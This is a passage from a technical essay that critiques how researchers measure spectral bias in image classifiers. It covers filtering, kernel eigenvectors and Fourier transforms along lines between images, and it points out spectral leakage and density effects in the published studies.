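where $p$ is the density of the data. This is the Fourier transform of the product $f\cdot p$, not of $f$ alone. If $f$ equals 1 everywhere, it has no content at any frequency except zero, yet the sum gives $\hat p(k)$, the spectrum of the density itself. When the positions follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, for example, $\hat p(k)=e^{-2\pi^2s^2k^2}$. The constant function then appears to contain a wave of size 0.82 with one cycle per ten standard deviations. For any other $f$, the density blurs the spectrum, because each wave in $f$ spreads over neighbouring frequencies.

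This weakens the finding that low frequencies dominate the labels. Suppose someone labels a random tenth of 60,000 images 1 and the rest 0. These labels have nothing to do with the images, but their spectrum is roughly $0.1\,\hat p(k)$ plus random fluctuations of about 0.0012, so it starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of about 80 as $k$ grows. Xu and colleagues plot the real labels' amplitudes on a scale from 0.1 down to 0.001, about the same range. One would have to subtract the mean label first, as Kiessling and Thor do in their Monte Carlo estimate. The random labels would then have a flat spectrum, and any remaining low-frequency peak would come from the real labels.

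The density also gives low frequencies a head start in training. An untrained classifier with ten equally common classes often outputs about 0.1 for each class on every image. This constant matches the labels at frequency zero, and it can partly match them at nearby frequencies, where $\hat p(k)$ is still large. So a low frequency can look half learned before the network distinguishes any two images. The head start doesn't explain the order in which the network learns higher frequencies, where $\hat p(k)$ is close to zero.

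### Splitting the outputs with a filter

To cover all directions at once, Xu and colleagues give up individual frequencies and compare two broad bands. They replace each label by a weighted average over the dataset,

$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac1{C_i}\sum_j y_j\,G_{ij},\qquad G_{ij}=e^{-|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j|^2/2\delta},\qquad C_i=\sum_jG_{ij},$$

and call the remainder $y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$. They split the network's outputs $h_i$ in the same way and compute a relative error for each band:

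$$e_{\text{low}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}-h_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}},$$

with the same formula for $e_{\text{high}}$. The network trains as usual on the original labels.

If the data were dense and evenly spread, this averaging would multiply each wave's coefficient by $e^{-\delta k^2/2}$, with $k$ in radians per unit of distance. For $\delta=3$, a wave with one cycle per 10.9 units keeps 61% of its amplitude, and a wave with twice that frequency keeps 14%.

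Xu and colleagues tested a fully connected tanh network on MNIST and two networks on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network and the 16-layer image classifier VGG16. They tried a wide range of $\delta$ and showed results for values between 3 and 10. In every case $e_{\text{low}}$ fell much faster than $e_{\text{high}}$. The MNIST network used squared error and the other two used cross-entropy, so the result isn't specific to one loss function.

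Rearranging the definition shows which images the high band measures:

$$y_i^{\text{high}}=\frac1{C_i}\sum_jG_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

An image contributes to $e_{\text{high}}$ only if some image within the filter's reach has a different label. So $e_{\text{high}}$ depends mostly on images close to another class, which are probably the hardest for almost any learning algorithm to classify. One can fairly call the result spectral bias, because a label that changes over a short distance has high frequency. But one could describe much the same result without Fourier analysis, by saying that networks learn hard images last.

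The method fails when the filter is narrower than the distance between neighbouring images. The only sizeable term in each image's average is then its own, with $G_{ii}=1$, so the smoothed part nearly equals the output and the remainder is close to zero. The "low" band then contains almost everything, including the fastest variation in the labels. Its error $e_{\text{low}}$ is close to the ordinary training error, and $e_{\text{high}}$ is a ratio of two tiny numbers.

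Whether this happens depends on what $\delta$ means. Xu and colleagues define it as the variance of the filter in their 2019 paper, as in the formula above, but call it the standard deviation in their overview. If an image's nearest neighbour is 6 units away and $\delta=3$, the neighbour's weight is 0.0025 under the first definition and 0.14 under the second.

A very wide filter causes the opposite problem, because it makes every smoothed value close to the mean over the whole dataset. An untrained classifier that outputs 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes already matches this mean, so it passes the test $e_{\text{low}}<e_{\text{high}}$ before it has learned anything.

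A useful width has to lie between these extremes, but in high dimensions there may not be one. Suppose 60,000 points are drawn from a normal distribution in 784 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each. Nearly all pairs are about 40 units apart, so a point has no close neighbours. With a filter of standard deviation 7, the point's own output makes up about 99% of its smoothed value. With a standard deviation of 10, its share is about 4%, and the rest is close to a plain average over the whole dataset. The filter doesn't average over a local neighbourhood at any width, so it can only separate the mean from everything else.

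The problem is less severe for real images because they cluster, and many MNIST digits have near neighbours of the same class. Still, anyone using the method should report the typical value of $1/C_i$, which is the share of the smoothed value that comes from the image itself. If this share is near 1, the filter has left the value almost unchanged.

### The same filter inside a network

Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, apply the filter to the hidden layers of a network. They take the outputs of one layer as the inputs $\mathbf x_i$ and keep the original labels $y_i$. This gives the function that the remaining layers have to learn. They compute the share of its power that survives the filter,

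$$\text{LFR}=\frac{\sum_i|y_i^{\text{low}}|^2}{\sum_i|y_i|^2},$$

for a range of filter widths. The rate at which this share changes with $1/\delta$ peaks where the function has most of its power. For a single sine wave in one dimension, the peak moves to larger $1/\delta$ as the wave gets faster, as it should.

Xu and Zhou compared four versions of ResNet18, a convolutional network with residual connections, on CIFAR-10. The versions had different numbers of convolutional blocks but the same two fully connected layers at the end. The deeper versions reached a given training accuracy in fewer passes through the data. Before training, the function left for the last layers to learn had higher frequencies in the deeper versions, but it moved to low frequencies faster during training. Within a single MNIST network of five equally wide hidden layers, the peak frequency after training fell from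 each layer to the next. They conclude that deeper networks learn faster because their early layers turn the task into a low-frequency one that the later layers can learn quickly.

The pattern reverses in very deep networks without residual connections. When Xu and Zhou trained such networks with 20, 60 and 80 layers on MNIST, the deeper ones learned more slowly and their last layers had higher frequencies to fit. With residual connections, depth made almost no difference to learning speed or frequency. So higher measured frequency still went with slower learning, even when adding layers caused the slowdown.

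I'm less convinced by the direction of the explanation.

When a layer puts each class in its own well-separated cluster, the label is a low-frequency function of that layer's outputs. Every successful classifier has to separate the classes this way somewhere, so a faster drop in frequency could reflect faster learning rather than cause it. Scale also affects the measurement, because doubling all of a layer's outputs halves every frequency. Xu and Zhou rescale each unit's output to lie between $-1$ and 1, and report similar results without this step.

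### Kernel eigenvectors instead of waves

Hong and colleagues argue that ordinary waves are unsuitable for analyzing sparse data in many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, one can choose about $2^d$ frequency vectors no longer than 1 that are all at least $\tfrac12$ apart. A dataset of $N$ images reduces each wave to a list of $N$ values. At most $N$ such lists can be linearly independent, so any further wave equals a combination of the others on the dataset. Telling even these slow waves apart would require a number of images that grows exponentially with $d$, and MNIST has 60,000 training images for 784 dimensions. Aliasing therefore affects low frequencies here as well as high ones.

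Rahaman and colleagues had already used a substitute in their Experiment 4. They start from the matrix

$$K_{ij}=e^{-|\mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j|^2/\sigma^2},$$

which holds the similarity of every pair of images. An eigenvector $\mathbf v_n$ of this matrix is the counterpart of an eigenfunction, with one number per image. Multiplication by $K$ adds up values over nearby images. A pattern that varies slowly across the dataset survives this and has a large eigenvalue, while a pattern that changes sign between neighbours nearly cancels and has a small one. Rahaman and colleagues number the eigenvectors from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest and define the spectrum of $f$ as

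$$\tilde f[n]=\sum_i f(\mathbf x_i)\,v_n(\mathbf x_i).$$

Because the eigenvectors are orthonormal, Parseval's theorem holds exactly on the dataset. This means the squared coefficients of the network's error add up to its total squared error, which is not true with the projection method.

For the experiment, they added noise to the labels of MNIST images from two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and trained the same kind of network as in Experiment 1 on the noisy labels. The noise contained every eigenvector, with an amplitude proportional to $(n/N)^2$, so about 97% of its power lay in the upper half of the indices. At around the 200th iteration, the network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels, and its error against the clean labels was at its lowest. The network then fitted the noise, and the error rose. This error was measured on the training images, so the experiment shows the order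 of fitting but not how well the network does on new images. Xu and colleagues also object that adding noise contaminates the training data, whereas projection and filtering leave the labels unchanged.

Hong and colleagues repeated the test with 2,000 images of two digits and compared ReLU with their hat activation. The hat network had fitted all the components by iteration 200, while the ReLU network was still far behind on those with high indices. So the choice of eigenvectors doesn't by itself force a low-to-high order. The network's own neural tangent kernel would make that order almost automatic in a very wide network, because its eigenvalues set the learning speeds, whereas the Gaussian kernel depends only on the images.

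The index $n$ resembles a frequency because it orders the eigenvectors from slow variation to fast. For 50 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, Rahaman and colleagues took the discrete Fourier transform of all 50 eigenvectors and found that the index coincided with the frequency. In more dimensions the index grows much faster than the frequency, because many waves have frequency vectors of the same length. Hong and colleagues note that on a box whose opposite sides join up, the eigenfunctions of Gaussian averaging are exactly the Fourier waves, with eigenvalues that fall as the frequency vector gets longer. In one dimension, the first 2,000 of them reach 1,000 cycles. In twelve dimensions, the first 2,049 are one constant, 24 waves of frequency 1, 264 of frequency $\sqrt2$ and 1,760 of frequency $\sqrt3$, so an index of 2,000 corresponds to only 1.7 cycles. A plot over $n$ can therefore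 look like a wide spectrum but cover a very narrow range of frequencies.

The index also has no direction or unit, and its meaning changes if one adds images or alters $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distance between neighbours, $K$ is nearly the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are close to 1 and the order of its eigenvectors is arbitrary. A filter that is too narrow fails in the same way.

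### Larger models, and how far the methods agree

VGG16 and ResNet18 are both convolutional networks, and small by current standards. The three methods could also be applied to transformers, since they need only outputs and distances between inputs. But recent work on frequency in transformers often concerns the frequencies in an image rather than those of the function the network learns. *Beyond Compression* (2026), for example, studies how accessible different image frequencies are at each layer of a vision model, and cites an earlier argument that self-attention progressively removes the high ones. *Frequency Regularization* (2025) leaves it to future work whether vision transformers have the same spectral bias as convolutional networks. It suggests that their bias may be weaker because attention covers the whole image at once, which also sounds like a point about image frequency. *Understanding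 the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) relates a frequency bias in large forecasting models to the work of Rahaman, Xu and others, but a time series has frequencies of its own, which can also be confused with those of the learned function.

For the smaller networks, projection, filtering and kernel eigenvectors all show that slow variation is learned first. These results are only partly independent, because filtering and kernel eigenvectors are so closely related that they could hardly disagree. The filter is the kernel matrix $K$ with $\sigma^2=2\delta$ and each row divided by its sum. If the row sums are equal, smoothing multiplies each coefficient $\tilde f[n]$ by a number proportional to its eigenvalue, so $e_{\text{low}}$ weights the error toward small $n$ and $e_{\text{high}}$ weights it toward large $n$. Projection is a more independent check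 because it uses actual waves and no kernel, though it covers few directions and its results also depend on the density of the data.

Together, the results make it quite likely that these networks first fit what many similar images have in common, and only later the differences between close neighbours. But as in Rahaman's one-dimensional experiment, the measurements cover only the data points. To detect oscillations elsewhere, one must evaluate the network between the images, for instance along lines that join them.

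## What do Fourier transforms along lines through image space show?

Along a line through image space, a classifier with thousands of inputs becomes a function of one number. The line consists of the images $\mathbf x_0+t\mathbf v$, where $\mathbf x_0$ is a starting image and $\mathbf v$ is a direction of unit length. The network's outputs for any one class at equally spaced values of $t$ form a curve, and the DFT gives its spectrum. With 128 points per line, 500 lines take only 64,000 evaluations. Unlike the sums over a dataset, this measurement covers inputs around and between the images. But the spectrum needs careful interpretation, because a line crosses most waves at an angle and the network's outputs at its two ends usually differ.

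### How fast a wave looks from a line

Suppose the network's function is a sum of waves with frequency vectors $\mathbf k$ and coefficients $c_{\mathbf k}$. On the line it becomes

$$f(\mathbf x_0+t\mathbf v)=\sum_{\mathbf k}\left(c_{\mathbf k}\,e^{2\pi i\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf x_0}\right)e^{2\pi i(\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v)t}.$$

Each wave keeps its amplitude, but its frequency along the line is $|\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v|$, which equals $|\mathbf k|$ only if the line is parallel to $\mathbf k$.

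A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 inputs. The squared entries of $\mathbf v$ add up to 1, so each averages $1/3072$ over random directions. The root-mean-square value of $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v$ is then $|\mathbf k|/\sqrt{3072}$, or about $|\mathbf k|/55$. A wave's frequency along a random line is therefore typically about 55 times lower than along the wave's own direction, and it is at least 28 times lower for 95% of lines. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that networks usually take in at 224 by 224 pixels, the typical factor is 388.

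Different waves can also produce a peak at the same frequency. A peak at one cycle per unit of distance could come from a wave of frequency 1 that runs along the line, or from a wave of frequency 55 that crosses it at 89 degrees. Even without sampling errors, the frequency measured along a line is only a lower bound on the frequency of the wave that produced it.

The far tail of the spectrum is even less informative. The line's coefficient at frequency $s$ adds up all waves with $\mathbf k\cdot\mathbf v=s$, including those from the few directions in which Rahaman and colleagues found that the spectrum decays slowly, so a ReLU network has an $s^{-2}$ tail along almost any line.

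Two photographs differ mainly in broad patches of light and dark, because the waves in a natural image have amplitudes roughly inversely proportional to their image frequency. The line from one photograph to another is therefore more closely aligned with coarse patterns than a random direction would be. Along this line, function waves that run along coarse patterns appear at closer to their true frequency than those that run along fine patterns.

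### Short segments around each image

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2020), in *Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs*, used short random lines to study epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises, and then falls again as training continues. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The second fall is puzzling if networks only add higher frequencies as they train, because continuing to add them to memorise wrong labels should keep making the network worse on new images.

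For an image $\mathbf x$, they drew a random unit vector $\mathbf v$ and took $N=128$ equally spaced points from $\mathbf x-h\mathbf v$ to $\mathbf x+h\mathbf v$, with $h=0.5$ and pixel values between 0 and 1. For the logit $f_c$ of class $c$ they computed

$$\tilde f_{c,\mathbf x}(k)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}f_c\left(\mathbf x+\tfrac{2n-N-1}{N-1}\,h\,\mathbf v\right)e^{-2\pi ikn/N}.$$

They averaged the squared size of this coefficient over classes and over 500 images to get the power $A_k$, and reported

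$$R_k=\log\frac{A_k}{\sum_jA_j}.$$

After every epoch they drew a new set of 500 training images. The computation doesn't use the labels.

The experiments used ResNet and VGG networks trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN, with 10% of the training labels randomly shuffled. At first, the test error fell quickly and the spectrum was mostly low-frequency, while the networks' predictions still disagreed with most of the shuffled labels. As the networks began to memorise those labels, the test error rose a little and the share of high frequencies grew rapidly. Around the time the test error started its second descent, the high-frequency share began to shrink, although the networks still reproduced the shuffled labels.

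To check the timing, Zhang and colleagues trained two networks on each dataset with 10% and 20% of labels shuffled, five times each. The epoch at which the summed $R_k$ peaked correlated with the epoch at which the test error peaked (0.88), and more strongly with the epoch at which the network was memorising shuffled labels fastest (0.92). These coefficients pool three datasets and several architectures, so they may partly reflect that all these peaks come later on some datasets than on others. When they varied the width of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the peaks of the spectrum and the test error also moved together, which makes a coincidence less likely.

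The spectrum looked much the same on test images as on training images, which suggests that one could detect the second descent without setting aside test data. But Zhang and colleagues found no direct link between the spectrum's peak and the epoch with the lowest test error before overfitting, which is the epoch most people would want to detect.

It is less clear what kind of variation rose and fell. The ends of each segment are only 0.5 from the image. Moving that far in a random direction changes a typical pixel value by 0.009, a little over two of the usual 256 brightness levels. A wave needs a frequency of about 55 cycles per unit of distance to complete one cycle on such a segment. Slower waves complete only part of a cycle, which looks like a straight or slightly curved slope and leaks into every frequency of the DFT.

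Suppose a logit has the value $f_0$ at the image and rises in a straight line by $g$ over the whole segment. At frequencies well below the sampling limit,

$$\frac{A_k}{A_0}\approx\frac{g^2}{4\pi^2k^2f_0^2}.$$

If the slope doubles relative to the size of the logit, this ratio quadruples at every frequency. Zhang and colleagues' formula is a plain DFT that doesn't apply a window or subtract a trend, and the sum in the denominator of $R_k$ includes the constant term $A_0$. A rise and fall in $R_k$ could therefore come from logits that become steeper and then flatter, with no change in how often they oscillate. That would be a real change in the function and could matter for the test error, but it wouldn't be evidence about fast oscillations. Subtracting the straight line between the two ends of each segment would distinguish changes in slope from changes in oscillation.

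### On the data and off it

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network can become flatter while still fitting the shuffled labels because its function behaves differently on the data manifold and away from it. On the manifold, the network needs high frequencies to fit a wrongly labelled image surrounded by correctly labelled neighbours. Away from it, no training label constrains the output, so the function can become smoother without raising the training error.

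They tested this on a data manifold made of two short lines in three-dimensional space. The points of class 0 lie on a line through $(0.1,0.1,0.1)$ in the direction $(1,-1,0)$, and the points of class 1 lie on a line through $(-0.1,-0.1,-0.1)$ in the direction $(1,1,-2)$. The plane where the coordinates add up to zero separates the two lines. They took 51 training points from each line and, after giving one class 0 point the wrong label, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

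They then computed the spectrum along the class-0 line and along a third line, which crosses it at a right angle and contains no other training data. On the class-0 line, the network kept adding high frequencies to fit the wrong label, and its accuracy dropped slightly after it memorised that label. On the perpendicular line, the spectrum shifted toward low frequencies after memorisation, and accuracy kept improving.

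In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction points almost entirely away from any low-dimensional data manifold. If the toy example carries over, the random segments in the image experiments mainly measured the function off the manifold, where we would expect a late decline. But the toy example has only three dimensions and one wrong label, so it shows only that the function can behave differently on and off the manifold.

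Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, measured variation closer to the data. They altered copies of each training image by removing some of its faintest components, and joined increasingly altered copies into short paths. They then computed the slope and curvature of the training loss with respect to the input along these paths. They trained convolutional networks of 64 different widths for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong.

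Slope and curvature were both largest in networks just wide enough to fit every training label, where test error also peaked. Both fell again in wider networks, even around images with wrong labels. In networks wide enough to fit the data, the slope also rose and fell during training. This result seems to contradict the toy account, under which high frequencies on the manifold should persist.

However, both results could be right, because Gamba and colleagues measured the loss, while Zhang and colleagues measured the logits. The slope of the cross-entropy loss is a sum of the logits' slopes, each multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. As the network grows confident in a training label, these differences shrink toward zero, and the loss becomes flat even if the logits remain steep.

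A smoother function also doesn't guarantee better predictions. When Gamba and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, the loss around training images still became smoother in the widest networks, while test accuracy stayed close to chance. In another experiment, they corrupted 80% of the labels in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The second descent appeared only in the clean classes, although the loss was smooth around images from both clean and corrupted classes. A network that is smooth around a training image tends to give nearby images the same label, which helps only if that label is right.

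Other explanations of epoch-wise double descent don't rely on a decline in high frequencies. *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) attributes it to features that the network learns at different speeds. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) tests a similar idea by removing the components along which the images vary least. The second descent weakened as more components were removed, and vanished when only the 100 largest remained, which account for 90% of the variance. So slow-to-learn features in the images seem necessary for the effect, at least in that experiment. The decline in $R_k$ could then accompany the second descent without causing it.

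### Lines that join two images

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took measurements along much longer lines, each connecting two validation images, $\mathbf x_0$ and $\mathbf x_1$. The points in between are blends $(1-\lambda)\mathbf x_0+\lambda\mathbf x_1$, which look like double exposures. They separated within-class paths, whose ends belong to the same class, from between-class paths.

| Dataset | Models | Within-class paths | Between-class paths |
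|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 2,000 | 9,000 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

After rescaling the pixel values by their mean and standard deviation, they spaced neighbouring points 1 unit apart for CIFAR-10 and 7 units apart for ImageNet. A path typically had 50 to 100 points. They took the DFT of each class's predicted probability, averaged the coefficients' magnitudes over the classes, and computed the share of the total magnitude at frequencies above 0.05 cycles per point. A "high" frequency therefore completes a cycle in fewer than 20 points. On a path of 64 points, it completes at least four cycles from one image to the other.

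Their six CIFAR-10 models were convolutional networks with test accuracies from 89.4% to 95.8%. The more accurate models had a smaller share of high frequencies on paths within a class and a larger share on paths between classes. This gap also grew with longer training. They interpret this pattern as a sign that the network gathers each class into a smooth cluster and puts sharp boundaries between clusters.

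Other changes that raised accuracy had the same effect:

- More training images lowered the within-class share and slightly raised the between-class share in all six models.
- Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, widened the gap. RandAugment improved accuracy most and widened the gap most, followed by AutoAugment and then Mixup.
- In self-distillation, a new network learns from the outputs of a more strongly regularised copy of itself. The new network was more accurate than its teacher and had a lower within-class share.

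Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, the same kind of input that makes up the paths. Mild blending widened the gap or left it unchanged, while strong blending narrowed it and lowered accuracy. So training on such blends did not by itself produce the pattern.

The ImageNet results were less uniform. The gap between the two kinds of path grew during training in all ten models, which included ResNets, transformers and two CoAtNets (hybrids of convolution and attention). The within-class share fell or stayed level in the ResNets but rose in the CoAtNets, though more slowly than the between-class share. Most models also had more high-frequency content within classes whose images vary a lot than within more uniform classes, but the CoAtNets showed no clear relation between image variety and high-frequency content.

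### How much of the between-class result is leakage?

A between-class path starts at an image of one class and ends at an image of another. If the network classifies both correctly, its output must change along the path, as Fridovich-Keil and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix. The DFT treats the path as a loop, so the different outputs at the two ends create a jump where the loop closes.

One can calculate how much this jump contributes for a network that changes its output as gently as possible. On a path of 64 points, let the probability of the first class fall in a straight line from 1 to 0, while that of the second rises from 0 to 1 and all others stay at 0. For the rising ramp $n/63$, with $n$ from 0 to 63, the DFT magnitudes are

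$$|X_0|=32,\qquad |X_k|=\frac{64}{63}\cdot\frac{1}{2\sin(\pi k/64)}\quad(k\ge1).$$

The falling ramp has the same magnitudes. The cutoff of 0.05 lies between $k=3$ and $k=4$, so the magnitudes from $k=4$ to $k=32$ count as high-frequency. Their share of the total is 33%, or 57% without the constant term. (Counting negative frequencies separately raises the 33% to 42%.) A within-class path with a constant output has a high-frequency share of zero, so even the simplest transition between classes produces a large gap between the two kinds of path.

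The measure also ranks transitions in an unexpected order. The table compares the ramp with sudden switches from one class to the other.

| Output along a 64-point path | High-frequency share | Share without the constant term |
|---|---:|---:|
| No change | 0% | undefined |
| Ramp from one end to the other | 33% | 57% |
| Sudden switch a quarter of the way along | 31% | 49% |
| Sudden switch halfway along | 28% | 46% |

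The sudden switches score lower than the ramp, although they are the sharpest boundaries a network can have. The loop has two jumps, one at the switch and one where the last point returns to the first, and their waves partly cancel. For the same reason, a within-class path that crosses into another class for a quarter of its length gets 31%, the same as a between-class path that switches once, a quarter of the way along. A higher between-class share is therefore not evidence of sharper class boundaries.

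Leakage looks larger when measured by magnitude instead of power, because it produces a long tail of small coefficients. Only 17% of the ramp's variance lies above the cutoff.

Neither the method section nor the appendix on methodological details describes applying a window or removing a trend. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked the measure on known functions by adding waves of increasing frequency to the correct labels and confirming that the high-frequency share rose. But they used only within-class paths, so the underlying label never changed. The added waves also had frequencies of at most 0.05 cycles per unit of distance, and a wave's frequency along a line cannot exceed its full frequency. The rise in the share above 0.05 therefore seems to have come largely from the waves leaking across the cutoff.

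Leakage alone could even reproduce the trend across models of different accuracy. This would happen if a classifier were fully confident at every validation image, spread its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, and changed its output linearly along a path whenever its predictions at the two ends differed. A within-class path would then have a share of 33% if the classifier got only one end wrong, and zero if it got both right. At the 89.4% accuracy of the weakest CIFAR-10 model, the predictions would differ on 20% of within-class paths, so the average share would be 6.7%. At the 95.8% accuracy of the strongest, they would differ on 8%, and the average would be 2.7%. The between-class average would rise slightly, from 32.7% to 33.1%.

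This imaginary classifier has no sharp boundaries or ripples, yet it shows both halves of the published trend. It also matches the finding that extra training data clearly lowered the within-class share and only slightly raised the between-class share. The higher within-class share in diverse ImageNet classes could have a similar cause, since networks probably misclassify more images in those classes. This doesn't prove that the real networks behave like the imaginary one, but the trend can't support a claim about frequency until someone removes the effect of the end points, for example by using only within-class paths with two correct ends and subtracting the straight line from every path.

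Nobody seems to have repeated the study with such a correction in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is by Teney and colleagues, who took 200 paths of 100 points between training examples with different labels, and subtracted the straight line between the two end outputs before computing each path's total variation. This measure correctly ranks a sudden switch, which scores 1.97 on a 64-point path, above a ramp, which scores zero. For small fully connected networks that classified images, they found no clear correlation between accuracy and complexity on these paths. This is some evidence against the idea that accurate classifiers vary more between classes, although the networks were much simpler than those of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues.

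Chang and colleagues applied a similar measure to CLIP models but did not subtract the straight line. They added up the absolute changes in one logit along a path between two images of different classes, then divided by the distance between the images. If the logit moves steadily in one direction, this sum is the difference between its end values. This is the older measure that hardly changed when they smoothed one model's activations, although the model's CIFAR-10 accuracy rose from 96.01% to 96.69%. They explain that such measures can't distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs.

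### Logits or probabilities

The two main line studies also transform different outputs. Zhang and colleagues use logits, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use the probabilities that softmax computes from them. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 however large the logits grow.

Zhang and colleagues chose logits because multiplying all the weights of the last layer by a positive number changes neither the network's decisions nor the logits' relative measure $R_k$. The class with the highest score stays the same for every image, and each logit's spectrum is multiplied by that number. The probabilities do change, because larger logits push them closer to 0 or 1.

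If a two-class network's logit difference rises linearly from $-1$ to 1 along a 64-point path, the probability of the second class rises almost linearly from 0.27 to 0.73, and about 22% of its DFT magnitude lies above the cutoff of 0.05. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes the logit difference run from $-10$ to 10. The probability then stays near 0 for most of the first half of the path, climbs quickly around the middle and stays near 1, and the share above the cutoff rises to about 30%. The logits still change linearly, and their relative spectrum is unchanged.

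Rising confidence could therefore explain part of the increase in the between-class share during training. Networks trained with cross-entropy tend to keep increasing the size of their logits throughout training, even after their decisions have mostly stopped changing.

The spectrum of the logits can contain frequencies that don't affect predictions, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that number varies from image to image. For example, a network could add a high-frequency wave to all ten logits. Subtracting the average logit at each point removes such a wave. Logits also show spectral leakage on paths between classes, since they too differ at the two ends.

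These choices help explain why the two studies can report opposite trends. Zhang and colleagues find that high frequencies decline late in training, while Fridovich-Keil and colleagues find that they keep growing between classes. The studies also look at very different scales. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about a quarter of the full brightness range, so one unit of distance in the rescaled images is roughly a quarter of a unit in Zhang and colleagues' images. On a path between two photographs, a wave at the high-frequency cutoff of 0.05 completes a cycle in about 5 of Zhang and colleagues' units. Their segment around one photograph is 1 unit long, so it covers only a fifth of that cycle.

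## Which waves over the space of images does a classifier learn most easily?

Spectra along lines describe the function that a classifier has already learned. An experimenter can also choose a wave, add it to the training labels and measure how long the network takes to fit it. The experimenter then knows the wave's frequency exactly, even when the network has thousands of inputs, and doesn't need a Fourier transform.

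### A wave added to two classes of digits

In their Experiment 3, Rahaman and colleagues took MNIST images from two classes, with clean labels $\tau_0(\mathbf x)$ of 0 or 1. They trained the network from Experiment 1 with a squared-error loss on the altered labels

$$\tau_k(\mathbf x)=\tau_0(\mathbf x)+\beta\sin(k\|\mathbf x\|).$$

Here $\|\mathbf x\|$ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and $\beta$ sets the height of the wave. They measured the validation loss on separate images with clean labels, so fitting the wave raises this loss.

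When the wave's frequency $k$ was low, increasing its amplitude $\beta$ raised even the lowest validation loss of the run, because the network fitted the wave almost immediately. With a high $k$, the network learned to tell the digits apart before it learned the wave, so the loss dipped early in training and then rose, as in Experiment 4. Increasing $\beta$ at $k=0.5$ hardly affected the loss at the dip, so stopping training then would have given a good classifier even from badly distorted labels.

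It's unclear how fast these waves oscillated. With pixel values between 0 and 1, most MNIST digits have norms between roughly 6 and 13. If $k$ is in radians per unit, as the formula implies, a wave with $k=0.5$ has a period of 12.6 units and completes only about half a cycle over that range. If $k$ is in cycles per unit, as in the targets of Experiment 1, the wave completes about three and a half cycles, which fits the description "high-frequency" better. The order of learning is the same either way, but the frequencies are hard to compare with those from other papers.

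The choice of a radial wave matters more, although Rahaman and colleagues found the same main trends with waves along the principal axes of the data. They chose the radial wave because it oscillates along all directions at once, but it does so only starting from the all-black image. Starting from a digit of norm 9, a step of length 1 at right angles to the image vector changes the norm by less than 0.06, so the wave stays nearly constant. Two digits with the same norm get the same noise, however different they look. A network can therefore fit the wave by estimating the norm, which for an MNIST image mostly reflects how much ink it contains. How soon the network does so depends on how easily it can compute the norm, as well as on $k$.

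The test does distinguish between architectures. *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022) repeats it with Π-Nets, which multiply signals together so that the output is a polynomial in the inputs. Over 5,000 iterations with the same learning rate, the dip was visibly smaller for Π-Nets than for ordinary networks at frequencies from 0.3 to 1, and negligible at 0.1 and 0.2. Without the added wave, the two types of network performed identically. Π-Nets therefore fit the fast waves sooner than ordinary networks do. This agrees with the higher complexity that Teney and colleagues found in random networks with multiplicative gating.

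### Ten classes and modern networks

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues extended the test to CIFAR-10. A classifier with ten classes has a list of ten target probabilities for each image, so they could not simply add a wave to a single number. Instead, they used label smoothing, which takes some probability away from the correct class and divides it equally among all the classes. Normally the amount is the same for every image, but here it follows a wave:

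$$\bar{\mathbf y}=(1-S(\mathbf X))\,\mathbf y+\frac{S(\mathbf X)}{M},\qquad S(\mathbf X)=\alpha\left(1+\sin\left(2\pi f\left(\|\mathbf X\|-\mathbb E\|\mathbf X\|\right)\right)\right).$$

The vector $\mathbf y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, $M$ is the number of classes, and $\mathbb E\|\mathbf X\|$ is the average norm in the dataset. $S$ is between 0 and 1 when $\alpha$ is at most 0.5.

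Their score, called noise fitting, is the validation loss on the original labels minus the validation loss on the smoothed labels. They take its minimum over the whole of training, and a higher minimum means that the network fits the wave more readily. The reason becomes clearer if one writes out the two cross-entropy losses and subtracts them. Most terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{noise fitting}=-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}S(\mathbf X_j)\left(z_{j,\text{correct}}-\bar z_j\right),$$

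where $z_{j,\text{correct}}$ is the logit of the correct class for image $j$ and $\bar z_j$ is the average of its ten logits. The score is therefore the network's lead for the correct class, weighted by the amount of smoothing, with a minus sign.

An untrained network with equal logits scores 0. As it learns the classes, its lead grows and the score falls. When it learns the wave, it reduces its lead on the heavily smoothed images, and the score rises. With $\alpha=0.5$ and images spread evenly over the wave's cycle, a classifier that always favours the right class scores $-1.08$ if it fits only the average amount of smoothing and $-0.60$ if it fits the wave perfectly.

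A network that has barely learned the classes can also score close to 0, so the comparison is fair only between networks that classify about equally well. At frequency 0.039, wider versions of two types of convolutional network scored higher than narrower ones. Differences in accuracy don't explain this result, because the wider versions were also slightly more accurate on ordinary labels, which by itself should lower the score.

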